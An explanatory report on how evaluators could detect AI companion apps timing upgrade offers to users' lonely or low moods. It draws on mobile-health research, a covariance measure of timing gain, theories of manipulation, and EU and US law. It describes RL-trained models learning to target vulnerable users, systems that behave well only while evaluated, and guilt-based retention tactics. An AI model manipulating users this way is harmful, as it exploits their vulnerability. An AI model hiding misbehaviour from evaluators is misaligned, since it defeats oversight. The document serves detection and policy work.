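# Detecting whether AI assistants exploit users' momentary emotional receptivity

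## The question and the vocabulary it needs

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and hold conversations, and most run on large language models. Companion apps are assistants that people use mainly for company. The user chats with a character that keeps track of earlier conversations and replies warmly. Firms can adjust these products using records of user behavior, such as how long people stay, how they rate a reply and what they buy. A system that learns from such records could learn to pressure users when they are easiest to influence. Whether an outside evaluator could detect this is a measurement question that draws on psychology, health research and the testing of AI models.

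In a hypothetical case, a woman talks to a companion app most evenings. On most days, the app's character suggests the paid version at random, in about one conversation in ten. When she writes that she feels alone, it does so in about one in three. Each suggestion is polite and accurate, and she sees only one conversation at a time, so she has little chance of noticing a pattern that appears only across weeks of conversations.

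Each suggestion is an influence attempt, meaning a message, or part of one, that pushes the user towards something the operator or the system's training objective rewards, such as staying, buying, agreeing or rating highly. The raw count of these attempts could mislead, because it could rise when she is lonely even if the app does not respond to her mood. She may write for longer on those evenings, which gives the app more openings to mention the upgrade, or she may ask about voice calls, which only paying users get.

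### How the pattern could arise without anyone intending it

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one evening in five is lonely, and that an offer leads to a sale 5 percent of the time on lonely evenings and 2 percent on the others. A user who sees an offer every night may leave, so the system does best with about ten offers per hundred evenings. If those ten fall at random, two land on lonely evenings and eight on ordinary ones, and the expected number of sales is 0.26. If all ten land on lonely evenings, the expected number nearly doubles, to 0.5.

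A training procedure that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever came before a sale will push it towards the more profitable pattern. The system could learn to time offers to loneliness without any instruction to do so, as long as something in users' words correlates with buying, and "nobody's around tonight" could be such a signal. If offers had no downside, however, the system would learn to make them constantly, and there would be no timing to detect. If lonely people bought less than usual, it would learn to avoid making offers on lonely evenings. The worry therefore depends on the empirical claim that some passing states make people easier to influence.

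Training on rewards is one of three ways the pattern could arise. The simplest is by design, where a product team writes a rule that shows the offer after certain words. Anyone with access to the code can find that rule.

The learned kind has some experimental support. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The reward was feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulative strategies, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The models were rewarded for approval rather than sales or time spent, and they targeted a kind of user, not a moment in a user's day. The study therefore makes it plausible that models could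 learn to exploit timing, but doesn't demonstrate it.

The remaining origin is incidental imitation. Language models learn from human writing, and people who hear "I feel alone tonight" tend to answer with some version of "stay and talk to me." A model could reproduce that reply because a friend would write it, even if training never rewarded it. The reply may look exactly like a learned tactic for keeping the user online.

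It is rarely possible to tell these origins apart from a single transcript, but they should leave different traces. A habit imitated from human text should be present before the model is trained on engagement or sales, while a learned one should grow during that training and appear in whichever emotional states lead to reward, including those in which a friend would never ask for anything. The two can also mix, since reward training can strengthen an imitated habit. Knowing the origin may not help the user, but it matters more to whoever has to fix the system, because deleting a rule does not remove a habit that came from training.

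### Which person, and which moment

A trait is a lasting characteristic that distinguishes one person from another, such as gullibility or age. A momentary state is a condition that changes within hours or minutes, such as sadness, loneliness, stress or boredom. Addiction research has long distinguished the two. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris, 2023) describes a model of relapse in which stable background factors determine who is vulnerable and fluctuating factors determine when relapse occurs.

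The word "lonely" can describe a lasting trait or a passing state. Suppose a company sends chronically lonely customers more offers than other customers every evening, whatever their mood. In logs pooled across all customers, more offers would follow lonely messages than other messages, even though no customer's offers varied with that customer's own mood. This is targeting by trait, which may well be objectionable, but it differs from the behavior in the opening case. To detect timing by state, an evaluator has to compare the same person in different moods.

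Health researchers face the same difficulty when they program an app to respond to distress. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested two definitions in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*. One used a fixed cutoff of 5 or more on a seven-point scale for negative feelings, stress, loneliness or rumination. The other used a personal limit, set at the person's average plus twice a measure of how much their scores normally changed from one survey to the next. The fixed cutoff often triggers the app for people who normally score 5, so it mixes trait with state. The personal limit triggers it only when someone scores well above their own average, which is much closer to what "momentary" means.

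European law similarly gives people less protection in passing emotional states than in lasting conditions. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, a list that doesn't include temporary loneliness. A separate ban covers manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, these include techniques that exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The manipulation ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, unless the result was incidental and the company took appropriate preventive measures. But it also requires a substantial effect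 on the person's decision and significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely, so one subscription bought on a bad evening probably wouldn't qualify.

### Messages the system starts, and replies

An app can send a user a notification at a time its operator or algorithm sets, or it can reply once the user opens a conversation. Health researchers call programs that start contact "push" interventions and those that wait for the user "pull" interventions.

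Timing means something different for notifications and replies. A system that sends notifications chooses the hour. When a system replies, the user has already chosen the hour, perhaps because she was lonely, and the system chooses only whether to make an influence attempt at that turn of the conversation. Influence attempts that cluster at the turns when users are lonely might therefore be evidence against the app, whereas conversations that cluster on lonely evenings are not.

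A program that composes replies also has richer information than one that schedules notifications. It has the sentence the user has just typed, whereas the scheduler may have only the time, the phone's location and last week's usage.

### The framework from mobile health

The most developed vocabulary for this comes from smartphone programs that help people smoke less, gamble less or cope with low mood. Inbal Nahum-Shani, a behavioral scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues set out a framework for just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), health programs that use a person's changing state to decide what support to offer and when. Dowling and colleagues applied it to *GamblingLess: In-The-Moment*, an app for people who want to quit gambling or cut down. The terms need little adjustment to describe the invented companion app.

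| Term | Meaning | *GamblingLess* | Invented companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | A moment at which the system either acts or does not | Three check-ins a day, at semi-random times | Each turn of a conversation; each hour at which a notification could go out |
| Tailoring variable | Information on which the decision depends | Craving, confidence in resisting, expectations of what gambling will bring | What the user has written |
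| Intervention options | The things the system could do | Exercises that address those thoughts, or nothing | Suggest the upgrade, or say nothing about it |
| Decision rule | The link from information to action | If the person is available and reports, say, a strong craving, offer a suitable exercise | No written rule; training has set the odds of an offer |
| Proximal outcome | The short-term goal | No gambling episode soon afterwards | A sale that evening |
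| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | Less severe gambling symptoms | Revenue |

Doing nothing is one of the system's options. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a smoking study whose options were a prompt with an easy exercise, a prompt with a harder one, and no prompt. The moments when a system could have made an offer but did not are as informative as the moments when it did, so an evaluator needs data on both.

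The framework also names three states. In a state of vulnerability, a person is at heightened risk of a bad health outcome. In a state of opportunity, the person is open to a change for the better. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* (Henry, Blay-Tofey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an adult with social anxiety who is in a public place, where an app could encourage them to approach someone. In a state of receptivity, the person is able and willing to receive, process and use the support offered. Receptivity is specific to what is offered, so someone willing to do a one-minute breathing exercise may not be willing to fill in a questionnaire or listen to a sales pitch.

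The health studies give good reason to doubt that vulnerable people are necessarily receptive, or that a lonely user must be easy to persuade. *Optimizing just-in-time adaptive interventions for interpersonal distress* (Jaremba, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a trial of short mental exercises for people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, most of them students. The app offered an exercise whenever a person's answers to a brief survey moved more than one standard deviation from their own running average on low mood or on one of several ratings of their dealings with other people. Participants ignored 79.3 percent of the 5,892 offers, although they had just answered a survey on the same phone.

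When participants ignored the exercise is more informative than how often they did. Their odds of ignoring it rose by about a fifth when they were under higher stress, and by about the same amount when they were in a better mood. So stress and low mood, which most people would both call "distress," were associated with opposite responses. Jaremba and colleagues suggest a window of "manageable distress," in which people feel bad enough to want help but not so bad that they cannot use it. The results fit that reading, but the regression estimates a single slope for each variable, so it cannot by itself show that responsiveness peaks at moderate distress.

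A much smaller study by Elmer and colleagues points to the same conclusion. Its 25 participants, who were looking for psychotherapy, answered six surveys a day. At each survey, the app randomly chose what would trigger a suggestion to contact someone for support: distress above a fixed cutoff, distress above a personal limit, a "yes" when asked whether talking to someone would help right now, or nothing. People reported acting on the suggestion 22 or 23 percent of the time when distress had triggered it, and 43 percent of the time when their own "yes" had.

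That gap does not show that the suggestion had more effect after a "yes," because someone who has just said that talking would help may have been about to phone a friend anyway. Compared with similar moments when the app sent nothing, suggestions raised support seeking a little overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single trigger. This report therefore uses a second term alongside receptivity. Susceptibility is how much an influence attempt changes what a person does when it is made in a given state. People can respond at a high rate and still have low susceptibility if they would have done the same thing anyway.

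Some health programs now check the two states separately. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes a chat program for older adults with cognitive decline. When an answer indicated vulnerability, the program asked whether the person felt able and willing to do an activity later that day, and suggested one only if they said yes. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, a study in which participants examined their own use of a chatbot for stress, found that higher stress did not necessarily make them more open to support. Some prompts interrupted breaks that participants had taken to recover.

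A system that learns from sales will find the moments when people buy, which may be moments of boredom, or of relief after a bad day, rather than the moments when they are saddest. An evaluator who tests only for extra pressure on sad users could therefore pass a system that targets some other state.

### Why health research is a useful source

Henry and colleagues estimate that the framework is about ten years old. In that time, researchers have openly studied how to find the right moment to influence someone, for that person's benefit and with their consent. A company would have every reason to study the same problem in private. The researchers have also had to invent the methods, above all the micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each person again at every decision point, often hundreds of times.

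The University of Michigan's *Advancing mobile health interventions* also sets limits: such a program should act only when a state of vulnerability or opportunity occurs, avoid acting when that is unnecessary or potentially harmful, and reach people only when they are receptive. A system trained to increase sales is rewarded for reaching people when they are receptive, but not for meeting the other conditions. Both kinds of system can use the same information. *GamblingLess* uses reports of strong craving to decide when to offer help, and a betting company could use them to decide when to offer a free bet.

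The concepts are better developed than the evidence behind them. In *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) searched nine databases and found only five mental-health programs described as JITAIs. The programs often lacked elements the framework treats as essential, including receptivity, and their rules for when to act had little empirical support. The people in these studies had also volunteered, and Elmer and colleagues paid theirs at least 160 Swiss francs for answering half or more of the surveys. Most of the prompts required effort, such as doing an exercise or making a difficult phone call. A person too stressed for three minutes of mindfulness may still have the energy to tap an upgrade button.

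## What would count as exploiting a passing emotional state

Accusing an assistant of exploiting a passing mood involves three claims. The first is that the assistant tries to influence the user more often when she is in a certain state. Its timing contingency is the difference in its rate of attempts when only her state differs. The second is that she is more susceptible in that state, meaning that attempts influence her more. The third is that the influence does not serve her. The evidence for the first claim is the assistant's behavior, for the second the user's reactions, and for the third what happens to her afterwards.

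### Why one claim is not enough

Suppose a user tells a companion app "I had an awful day," and it replies "I'm sorry, do you want to tell me about it?" If the operator rewards long conversations, the question is an influence attempt, because it invites the user to stay. The app rarely asks cheerful users this question, so its timing contingency is large. But if talking helps the user, few people would call this exploitation, and ignoring the bad day would be worse.

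Higher susceptibility alone is also weak evidence of exploitation. An app might show the same upgrade banner at every tenth login and sell more upgrades on evenings when users feel bad. The firm profits from low moods, but its software does not respond to them. If the app offers an overpriced upgrade to everyone at the same rate, the problem is the price.

Even two of the claims together can fail to establish exploitation. *GamblingLess*, an app for people trying to gamble less, offers exercises when users report strong craving. If the exercises also work best then, the app has both a timing contingency and a matching rise in susceptibility, but its users installed it to get this help. Another app might push an overpriced plan at sad users, who turn out to be less likely to buy than usual. This is tactless and may hurt people, but the app gains nothing from their sadness.

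An app that pushes an overpriced plan at every turn of every conversation is harder to judge. It will do the most damage when people are in moods that make them least likely to resist. It takes advantage of those moods in an ordinary sense, but it doesn't time its attempts to them. Because it already ignores mood, preventing it from detecting mood would change nothing, but having it push the plan less often would help.

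### How much of the effect comes from timing

A short calculation separates the effect of when a system tries to influence a user from the effect of how often it tries. Let S be the user's state at a decision point, p(S) the chance that the system makes an attempt in that state, and b(S) how much an attempt raises the chance of the outcome the operator wants, compared with no attempt in the same state.

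In state S, the system adds p(S) × b(S) on average, which is the chance that it tries multiplied by the effect of trying. The average over all decision points, written E, splits into two parts:

E[p(S)b(S)] = E[p(S)] × E[b(S)] + Cov(p(S), b(S))

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same times. The equation is the definition of covariance, rearranged.

If the system's attempts were shuffled at random among all the decision points, their number would stay the same, but they would no longer have any connection with the user's mood, so each would have the average effect, E[b(S)]. The product E[p(S)] × E[b(S)] is therefore what the system would achieve with random timing. The covariance is the surplus that comes from the system's choice of moments, and this is the timing gain.

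Suppose a user is calm at 80 percent of decision points and low at 20 percent. The system makes attempts at 10 percent of the calm moments and 40 percent of the low ones. An attempt raises her chance of buying by 2 percentage points when she is calm and by 10 when she is low. Over 1,000 decision points, the expected numbers are:

| State | Decision points | Attempts, system's timing | Extra purchases | Attempts, shuffled | Extra purchases |
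|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 80 | 1.6 | 128 | 2.56 |
| Low | 200 | 80 | 8.0 | 32 | 3.20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 9.6 | 160 | 5.76 |

The system's own timing raises the chance of a purchase by 0.96 percentage points per decision point. Shuffled timing would raise it by 0.576 points, which is the average attempt rate of 16 percent times the average effect of 3.6 points. The difference of 0.384 points is the timing gain, which is 40 percent of the total effect.

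With only two states, the covariance is the share of time spent in one state, times the share spent in the other, times the difference in attempt rates, times the difference in effects. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.384. The gain is zero if the system tries equally often in both states, however susceptible she is when low, or if attempts work equally well in both.

The gain can be negative. A system that made offers at 20 percent of calm moments and none at low moments would still make 160 attempts, but they would add only 3.2 purchases. Considerate timing would lose this operator sales, so training on sales alone would not produce it.

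A system with a timing gain of zero can still put pressure on users at low moments. If a system made attempts at 40 percent of all moments, it would have no timing gain, but it would make the same 80 attempts at low moments as the system in the table and get the same 8 purchases from them. The covariance measures how selective a system is, so an evaluator who also wants to know how much pressure users face at low moments has to report that separately.

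When the data come from many people, the evaluator should shuffle each person's attempts only among that person's own decision points. A covariance pooled across everyone combines the average covariance within each person with the covariance between people's average attempt rates and their average susceptibility. An assistant that targets generally susceptible people, regardless of their momentary state, could therefore produce a large pooled covariance.

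This way of splitting the effect combines existing ideas. The covariance identity is textbook material, statisticians routinely shuffle data to see what chance would produce, and mobile-health researchers already estimate how effects vary with a person's state. But the split is not an established measure of manipulation, and there is no agreed threshold above which a timing gain is too large.

### What the calculation assumes

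This calculation assumes that every attempt uses the same message. If the app's pitch is warmer or more insistent on evenings when the user feels low, the 10-point effect reflects both the wording and the timing. The evaluator then has to either hold the wording fixed or describe the result as the combined gain from timing and tailoring.

It also assumes no carry-over, meaning that one attempt doesn't alter the effect of the next. But users tire of offers, and the fifth offer of a bad evening may do nothing or may drive the user away. Low moments tend to cluster, with several in one evening, so a system that targets them will bunch its attempts, while shuffling spreads them out.

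A third assumption is that earlier attempts did not cause the user's state. Suppose the app's character sulks whenever the user leaves, the user feels guilty the next day, and the app then makes its offer. Shuffling the attempts would change how often the user feels low, so the split between calm and low moments would not stay fixed. The formula takes moods as given, so it leaves out what may be the worst case, in which a system creates the mood it then exploits.

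A calculation with only two emotional states may also understate the timing gain. A language model has whole sentences to work from, so it may be able to distinguish a user in a low mood who is worried about money from one who is lonely. If it picks the more persuadable moments within the category "low," the calculation will miss that part of the gain.

### What rival accounts of manipulation would require

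The covariance concerns the operator's gain. Philosophers and legal scholars have disagreed about what else makes influence manipulative, and an evaluator would look for different evidence depending on which account they followed.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as hidden influence. Their article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decision-making. The opening cases in *Online Manipulation* include investigative journalists' reports that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure."

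In the invented companion app, the woman sees every offer, but she cannot see that her words changed the odds of getting one. On the hidden-influence account, an evaluator would need to show that the system responds to mood and that users don't know it does. The evaluator could ask users whether they know, and could also tell a randomly chosen half of them that offers become more frequent when they sound lonely, then check whether the offers lose some of their effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes a related approach. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures shifts in people's beliefs to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter it.

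Defining manipulation by its secrecy is awkward, though, because a guilt trip often works on people who know exactly what the other person is doing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire. An operator could also disclose the timing in its terms of service, which would make it formally open, but a lonely user would be no harder to persuade. One philosophical alternative defines manipulation as careless influence, which can be entirely open. On that view, the evaluator would ask whether anything in the system's design or training gives weight to the user's own reasons. A system trained only to increase sales would have trouble meeting that standard.

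*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) starts from the power of firms. It argues that companies that study consumers closely can uncover frailty in a particular individual and even trigger it. They can also reach people at any time, instead of waiting for them to come to the market. To apply this account to an assistant, an evaluator would show that the operator has information about a person's state, that the system uses it, and that the person loses money or privacy as a result. Secrecy would strengthen the case but isn't essential. Because the account includes triggering frailty, it also covers the sulking character, which the covariance misses.

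*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) gives the account of manipulation that is easiest to turn into a test. It has four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward. Researchers can check for this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's messages through the user's choices to the reward, the system can raise its reward by influencing those choices. Carroll and colleagues point out that the incentive also depends on power, since a system that can hardly influence people gains little by trying. The system also gains nothing from timing its influence unless b(S) differs between states.

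The definition of intent is behavioral. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* explains that a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, even if it does not reason as a human does. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. An evaluator with access to training could test for intent directly by retraining a copy of the model, rewarding it only for sales made to calm users. If the copy shifts its offers to calm moments, the offers were following the reward, but if it still makes them when users are sad, imitation of human text is a better explanation.

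Evidence that an assistant times its influence to a user's emotional state, and that the user is more susceptible at those times, bears on incentives and intent. Evidence about whether the influence serves the user bears on harm. There is a good case for recording covertness separately instead of making it a condition of exploitation, because a user who once read in the settings that the app sells harder when she is lonely may be no better able to resist when it does.

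### The objection that all good communication is timed

Tact involves fitting messages to people's moods, so doing this is not wrong in itself. A friend waits for a quiet moment to raise a painful subject, and a good teacher explains something again when a student looks lost.

Whether a system exploits a passing state depends partly on whether it uses that state for the person's benefit. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe as beneficial a system that detects when drivers are drowsy and tells them to rest. The Commission regards a system as manipulative if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions in order to offer products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

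Many commercial cases lie between these two. A shop that moves its umbrellas to the door when it rains sells more of them because rain makes an umbrella more useful. Similarly, a companion app's voice calls might be worth more to a lonely user, but loneliness might also make her less careful with money. Either effect would make her more likely to buy and so raise b(S), which means that measuring b(S) cannot show which one is responsible.

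What happens after a purchase can help show whether the timing was exploitative. Suppose, in the worked example, that each extra purchase leaves the user $3 better off if she makes it when calm and $4 worse off if she makes it when low, judged by what she would say a month later. Over 1,000 decision points, the system's timing costs her $27.20, while shuffled timing would cost her $5.12. If purchases made in low moods were also worth $3 to her, the system's timing would leave her $28.80 better off, against $17.28 with shuffling. The operator gains the same amount from timing in both cases. An evaluator would therefore want to know whether people use what they bought on bad evenings, and whether they cancel or regret those purchases more often than ones made on good evenings.

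Another reply is based on consent. Users of *GamblingLess* want an app that acts when craving is strong. The Commission similarly says that a language-learning program may use subliminal techniques without manipulating anyone, if it is transparent and users freely agree. An evaluator could ask people, while they are calm, whether they would want a companion app to make more offers when they are lonely. Their answers would be informative but not decisive, because calm people may underestimate how much they would welcome company when lonely. Ticking a box at sign-up would be very weak evidence of consent.

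These replies answer the objection in principle but make the evaluator's job harder. An evaluator can detect timing contingency from the system's outputs alone, but judging whether the system exploited the user also requires evidence about the user's life after the conversation.

### What European law reaches

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative and exploitative systems since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission excludes temporary loneliness from the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), because anyone may experience it, whatever their social or economic position. Temporary situations can still qualify, and the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness can count as a specific social or economic situation, which the ban covers. It adds that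 the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of loneliness instead.

That ban applies only if there is significant harm and the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. No human has to intend the manipulation, because the Commission includes techniques that a system learned from manipulative examples in its training data or by gaming the human feedback used to train it.

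The Commission's example of secret emotion inference is close to the companion app case, with two differences. The shoppers in the example face higher prices, while the woman gets the usual offer. And the example illustrates the line between manipulation and lawful persuasion, so the ban would apply to a real system of that kind only if it also met the harm condition.

Most cases based on timing would probably fail on the harm requirement. The effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so a regulator could not simply add up millions of trivial purchases. Repeated effects on one person carry more weight, because the Commission considers cumulative effects and treats brief, reversible harm as more serious when it happens often. It says a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent could cause significant harm, including suicidal behavior. An app that detects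 emotions only to be more appealing falls outside the ban unless serious harm or unhealthy dependency is reasonably likely.

Some of the Commission's other positions would help an evaluator. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they may look at specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalized. That would help when a pattern appears only within one person's history. The Commission's examples of deceptive behavior also include a system that recognizes when it is being evaluated, stops misbehaving, and resumes afterwards. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly.

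The comparison with shuffled timing provides evidence about one of these conditions, that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. In the worked example, the system's timing produced 3.84 purchases per thousand decision points that random timing would not have. That figure does not measure whether anyone's judgment was impaired or how badly off the buyers were.

Consumer law sets a lower threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. The Commission notes that authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The text consolidated in September (European Union, 2026) covers digital services and content as products.

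Article 9 of the directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 9 Use of harassment, coercion and undue influence* (2005), also requires authorities to consider a practice's "timing, location, nature or persistence" when they decide whether a trader used harassment, coercion or undue influence. They must also consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance that the trader knew about and that was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. These are factors to weigh, and the practice must also significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or be likely to.

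A recent bereavement could plausibly count as such a misfortune. An ordinary lonely evening probably would not, although repeated offers on such evenings might still matter because of their timing and persistence. The awareness condition is hard to apply to an AI system. If a model detects grief in a message and makes an offer, but no employee reads the conversation, it is unclear whether the trader was "aware" of the grief. A company that has seen test results showing that its model does this would have more trouble denying awareness.

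### What American companion-chatbot laws add

Several American states instead list particular kinds of messages and restrict their use with minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is under 18 or when the chatbot is directed at minors. These techniques include prompting the user to return for emotional support, simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, and soliciting purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

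The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also covers users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors. It too targets simulated distress when a user says goodbye, as well as rewards or affirmations meant to maximize time spent, whether or not they follow a variable schedule. A person who suffers a loss or injury from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

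Most of these messages are easier to test for than anything in the European rules. An evaluator can pose as a teenager, say goodbye and read the reply, without measuring susceptibility or harm. If the chatbot pleads with the user to stay, the evaluator then has to establish whether the operator took reasonable measures to prevent it. But a goodbye is an event in a conversation rather than a mood, and neither law restricts making more offers to a user who seems lonely. A polite upgrade offer that appeared three times as often on evenings when the user seemed lonely could comply with both laws, provided it did not present the purchase as necessary to the relationship.

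New York has gone further with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. It defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and bans them for users under 18 from January 1, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The banned behavior includes flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the reporter that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The earlier objection about tact therefore also applies to enforcing the law.

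California's first companion-chatbot law has no comparable ban on manipulative techniques, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). A newer law, signed in September 2026, sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. It also requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. ABC News reports that California now requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. If auditors get access to conversation logs, that requirement could do more than a list of forbidden messages to reveal whether chatbots time what they say to users' moods.

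The Washington, Oregon and New York bans on manipulative techniques would not help the woman with the companion app, because she is an adult. She would have to rely on general consumer-protection law. In a response to Calo, Vladeck suggested that regulators might be able to do more with their existing powers than Calo allowed, and warned that some limits on what companies may say could fail under the First Amendment.

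## Whether emotional states make people easier to influence

A system gains from timing its attempts to influence users only if those attempts work better in some moods than in others. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which psychologists induce a mood in randomly chosen participants, usually with a film clip, and then offer everyone something to buy or an argument to read. Because the participants are chosen at random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from preexisting differences between people who tend to be sad and people who don't. Psychologists call the induced feeling an incidental emotion because its cause is unrelated to the decision that follows.

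Most of these experiments don't quite measure susceptibility, because they give everyone the same offer and have no comparison group without one. That hardly matters for a water bottle that people can get only from the experimenter, but it would matter for an upgrade that users could buy from the settings menu at any time.

### Sadness and spending

Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, showed 199 people, mostly students, one of three clips of about four minutes each. The sad clip showed the death of a boy's mentor, the disgusting clip showed a man using a filthy toilet, and the neutral clip showed fish on the Great Barrier Reef. In what looked like an unrelated study, half the participants then chose between receiving a set of highlighters and various sums of cash. The other half already had the highlighters and chose between keeping and selling them.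 One randomly selected choice was carried out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

Sad participants would forgo more cash than neutral ones to get the highlighters, and would also accept less cash to part with them. Disgusted participants set lower prices in both cases, so two unpleasant feelings had opposite effects on what people would give up to get the same object. Lerner and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that sadness creates an urge to change one's circumstances, while disgust creates an urge to get rid of things and take in nothing new. If they are right, a sad user might be quicker both to take out a subscription and to drop one she already has. Rewarding an app for new sales would then train it to respond to sadness differently than rewarding it for keeping subscribers.

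In a follow-up, *Misery is not Miserly*, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008) paid 33 participants $10 each, showed them either the sad clip or the neutral one, and let them keep the money or spend any part of it on a water bottle. Sad participants offered $2.11 on average, compared with $0.56 in the neutral group. The effect appeared only among people who often used "I," "me," "my" and "myself" in an essay they wrote after the clip. A language model could easily detect this cue. But the researchers did not randomize self-focus, and the two groups wrote on different topics: sad participants described how a similar loss would affect them, and neutral participants described their daily activities.

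In *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) repeated the cash-or-object choice with 111 undergraduates, using new film clips and a water bottle as the object. They gave half the participants popcorn and a drink, expecting this small comfort to weaken the effect of sadness. The food and drink made no detectable difference, and sad participants again set higher prices.

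The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column gives the chance, from a standard power calculation, that an experiment of that size would produce a statistically significant result if the true effect were 0.43. Garg and colleagues got that figure by pooling their own result with the 2004 one.

| Experiment | People compared | Sad against neutral | d | Chance of a significant result |
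|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | 67 | About 30% more cash forgone | 0.49 | 41% |
| Cryder and colleagues | 31 | $2.11 against $0.56 | 1.41 | 21% |
| Garg and colleagues | 111 | $6.42 against $5.35 | 0.40 | 61% |

If the true effect is 0.43, the chance that all three experiments would succeed is only about 5 percent. Perhaps the effect is larger when people spend their own money, as Cryder's participants did, or perhaps other attempts failed and went unpublished. The pooled estimate comes from two studies and has a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. Lerner is an author of all three papers. Garg and colleagues call for much larger replications, preferably across several laboratories and with people other than North American students.

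*The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change* (Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by a different group, which showed happy, sad or neutral clips to 298 people in New Zealand. Participants then made 12 choices between hypothetical beaches that differed in water quality, clarity, fish stocks and distance from home. Mood had no significant effect on what they would give up for a cleaner beach, which repeated a null result from 2017. Because the choices were hypothetical, the experiment doesn't refute the effect on purchases, but it does count against the broader idea that sad people put a higher value on whatever someone offers them.

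Xu's team also filmed the participants and used software to estimate their emotions from their facial expressions. The sad clips made people report feeling less happy but didn't produce the expected change in their faces. Evaluators could therefore classify the same people differently depending on which measure of mood they use.

Cryder and colleagues asked about emotions only after the purchase, because earlier research had found that naming a feeling can weaken its influence on an unrelated decision. A survey before every offer might therefore shrink the effect it is meant to detect. A user who types "I feel so alone tonight" has also named her feeling, so she may be less affected by it than someone who has just watched a sad film and moved on to the next task.

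### Ego depletion as a warning

Psychologists once had far more evidence for ego depletion, another passing state. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used it are briefly worse at resisting temptation. Roy Baumeister and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1998. People who had to eat radishes while cookies sat in front of them gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. If the theory were correct, people would be easier to sell to at the end of a hard day.

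In a 2010 meta-analysis, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests and estimated the effect at d = 0.62. Six years later, 23 laboratories ran one agreed procedure on 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the task was a poor way to tire people out. Vohs then led a second project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, using procedures that supporters of the theory had helped to choose, and found an effect of 0.06.

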